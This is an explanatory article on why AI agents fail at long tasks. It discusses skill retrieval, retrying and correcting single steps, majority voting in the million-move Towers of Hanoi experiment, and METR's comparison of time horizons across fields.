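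Researchers can also supply a skill and see whether failures on long tasks disappear. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent written skills as it needs them in ALFWorld, the simulated household. In 26 games, the unaided agent had reached the 30-step limit on all three attempts, and its success rate was 1.3%. With the retrieved skills, its success rate was 76.9%.

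The gains also varied by chore. They averaged 9.7 percentage points on games that only require finding and placing an object, and 30.1 points on games with several stages. Length could explain that difference. However, success rose by 77.1 points on games that involve heating an object and by 37.3 on games that involve cooling one, although both require carrying the object to an appliance and then putting it away. Such a large difference between similar chores suggests that the agent was missing something specific about heating.

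Two things weaken this evidence. The system also tracks the agent's progress, so some of the improvement may come from the agent not losing its place. The 26 games were chosen because the unaided agent had failed them, and a few of those failures may have been bad luck.

### Retrying the failed step alone

If an agent fails a long task at a particular step, researchers can give it only that step, in a fresh context. Five tries are usually enough to tell whether the failure was a rare error or a weak skill. An agent that is 99% reliable on the step will get all five right 95% of the time, while one that is 40% reliable will do so 1% of the time.

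Meyerson and colleagues did something close to this before attempting a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. They took 10,000 random positions from the 20-disk puzzle and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini twice for the next move in each. The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, so it probably made roughly ten errors in each round, but it got no position wrong both times. Nearly all its errors in this puzzle were therefore chance failures.

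A step from a business project is harder to test alone, because removing it from the project can remove what made it difficult. In Liu and colleagues' social media tasks, agents sometimes ran a script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the simulated business rejected it. Usually the output broke a rule about which earlier sources it had to draw on, or did not account for how heavily the campaign was already using an audience. Such rejections rose from 3.4% of these submissions on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. If researchers asked an agent to repeat only the calculation, it would get it right every time, and they would wrongly conclude that its original failure was a slip.

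Choosing which step to retry can also give away the answer. "Check whether these two requirements contradict each other" is a much easier task than noticing the need to check in the middle of a project. A fair retry therefore gives the agent only what a competent person would have had at that moment. Running the retry both with and without the original history would also test for self-conditioning, since only the history would differ.

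### Correcting the first error

In this experiment, researchers watch a run until the first wrong step, replace that step with the right one, and let the agent continue. If the agent slipped by chance, it should do as well from there as one that never went wrong. If it has a skill gap, it will continue correctly until the next step of the same kind. To test for self-conditioning, researchers need two versions of the experiment, one that erases the error from the context and one that corrects it but leaves it visible.

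They can also correct every later error in the same way. Normally only the first error in a run is easy to interpret, because it may have caused the later ones. Correcting every error yields a list of separate errors. Small random errors would occur on each kind of step roughly in proportion to how common that kind is. Errors from a skill gap would cluster on one kind of step, and errors from self-conditioning would come in bursts if the original mistakes stayed in the context after being corrected.

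The existing evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues relied on Claude's reading of the records to estimate how often restoring an earlier state would have been enough, and the test in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* leaves the error uncorrected.

Somebody also has to identify the first error, which is easy in arithmetic but hard in software. A programmer might make an awkward design choice on the first day that causes no trouble until the tenth, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it was a mistake.

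### Voting on every step

Voting tests whether an agent's errors are random, and it is also a practical remedy if they are. Suppose that an agent tries a step three times and the majority wins. If it is right with probability p each time, and its wrong answers all agree, the majority is right when all three tries are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)). Together these come to:

success = 3p² − 2p³

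| Success on one try | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.999% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Taking a majority vote over three tries makes an agent more likely to give the answer it already tends to give. If the agent gets a step right 99% of the time, voting cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.03%. If it gets the step right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its success rate to 35%. If voting on each step greatly improves an agent's success on a long task, chance errors were causing failures. If the agent still fails at the same steps, it probably lacks the skills those steps require.

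The calculation underestimates how well voting works when wrong answers vary. If an agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong answer on each try, the right answer will be the most common one after enough tries. The calculation is too optimistic when the tries share a cause of error, such as a faulty history that pushes them all toward the same mistake. Voting also helps little when no two answers match exactly, as with essays or large programs, unless someone can tell which answers are equivalent.

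### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues carried out the largest test of voting. The prompt for each move contained the rules of the Towers of Hanoi, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to a fresh copy of the model.

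The researchers estimated several models' error rates and prices on a sample of moves. Small models that do not reason before answering had error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, so the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini. An answer won once it had three more votes than any other. If the error rate is one in a thousand and errors are independent, the formula for this rule gives a 99.9% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

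They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten. In one long answer, the model treated a disk as movable even though another disk was on top of it. It then counted three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. This resembles self-conditioning within a single answer. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

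Even so, the errors were not perfectly random. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. In the published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top when it was disk 2. If the model had made that mistake more often than it read the list correctly, voting would have selected the wrong move and ruined the run. A task that looks uniform can therefore still contain a very small skill gap.

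The puzzle took more than 3.1 million calls to the model, because each move needed at least three answers. Longer tasks need only a slightly bigger lead. At 99% accuracy, raising the lead by one vote cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only about one vote bigger. The total number of calls therefore grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

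Leaving the task unsplit costs much more. If a copy of the model makes m moves per call and is right with probability p on each, the researchers' formula multiplies the total cost by 1/p^(m − 1). With 99% accuracy and the same required lead, giving each copy 100 moves instead of one makes the task 2.7 times as expensive. Giving it 1,000 moves makes the task about 23,000 times as expensive, because two answers of that length almost never match.

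The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. At least in this puzzle, a longer task does not seem to make an error more likely at each step when every step starts with a fresh, short context.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about skill gaps, because they had little chance to appear. All million moves are of one kind, and the prompt explains how to make them. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out how to solve a problem) from execution, and they chose to test only execution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, also describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan. Still, models most often suggested the same strategy when they weren't given one.

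In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues began to study tasks that come without a plan. Copies of the model proposed ways to break up a multiplication problem, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and pairs of six-digit numbers 95% of the time. But multiplication has a textbook method, and the researchers think the main open question about their approach is whether there are important problems that nobody can split into such easy steps.

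### Time horizons in different fields

Comparing tasks from different fields that take people equally long provides a rough natural experiment on skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study led by Thomas Kwa, makes this comparison using nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people.

Kwa fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses for its own tasks, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. When a benchmark had results for individual tasks or several difficulty levels, he could estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. When it had only an overall score, he assumed the average steepness from METR's tasks, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave results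 within 25% of the full method's.

The task lengths are rougher than METR's usual ones. Kwa timed himself on one set of maths problems. For another set, from an exam he had taken four times at school, he estimated how long people should spend on each question. METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

| Field | T50 of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
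| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | No meaningful value |

METR found exponential or slightly faster growth wherever it could measure a trend. Agents that operate computers were about two years behind the leading group.

In some benchmarks, length hardly predicted success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would drop below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Long stretches of irrelevant footage could have hidden a stronger effect, so METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of the relevant footage. That length made little or no difference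 either.

METR's explanation is that answering a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps than answering one about a short video. That fits both accounts of why agents fail, since a longer video neither creates more chances for error nor requires more skills. The price of a job was also a poor measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of real freelance programming work, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones.

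The gap between programming and operating a computer is harder for the small-errors explanation to account for. If an agent had a single error rate per minute of human work, it would have the same horizon in both. A defender of that explanation could reply that an hour of work involves more steps in some fields than in others. Rein told AXRP in 2025 that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks. Fifty actions in a task that takes a person two hours is one for every 2.4 minutes of human time. A person using a mouse and keyboard may well act every three seconds, which is about 50 times as often. If each action carries the same risk of error, the agent's horizon should be about 50 times shorter for operating a computer than for programming, which is close to what METR found.

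The growth of horizons over time gives this reply some support. The number of steps in an hour of work doesn't change when a new model comes out. So if all steps share one error rate, halving that rate should double the horizon in every field at once. Computer use fits this prediction, because its horizon grew about as fast as horizons in other fields.

Other fields don't fit. Among the language models, the horizon's doubling time ranged from two months to six, which over a year means a 64-fold increase in one field and a fourfold increase in another. Noise could account for some of that difference. The horizon of Tesla's software doubled only about every 20 months, while the horizon on one set of maths contest problems doubled about every three, which is roughly a hundredfold increase over 20 months. But Tesla's software is a separate system from the language models, so this comparison is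 weak evidence about whether one agent has one error rate.

On the benchmark for operating a computer, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. A click therefore seems to have been riskier than other steps, as well as more frequent. METR adds that clicking might not explain the equally short horizons on websites, where agents could read the structure of the page as text. Still, an explanation based on small errors becomes one about uneven skills if it allows some kinds of step to be much riskier than others.

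Newer results also suggest that agents' skills are uneven. OpenAI's estimated success rates for its own agents vary widely with the type of research work. Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven businesses is more useful here because they measure a task's size by tool use instead of human time. Grok succeeded in 83% of the largest logistics tasks and none of the 30 largest manufacturing tasks. Allowing for luck, its true success rate in manufacturing could be as high as 9.5%. Even at that rate, a single error rate could explain the difference only if the manufacturing tasks had about 13 times as many risky steps as logistics tasks with the same volume of tool use.

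The models' rankings also changed with length. On the smallest tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash met 94.3% of its goals and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 88.9%. On the largest, Qwen3.8-Flash fell behind, with 48.9% to DeepSeek's 56.1%. If each model had one fixed error rate, the more reliable model should have stayed ahead at every length.

To settle the question of steps per hour, researchers would have to count the steps that tasks in different fields require and compare error rates per step. Rein said he finds the number of actions an intuitive measure of task length. He said METR had tried to analyse it but had found it hard to define and had gained few useful insights. He had become more pessimistic about the measure, though he thought he might try again.
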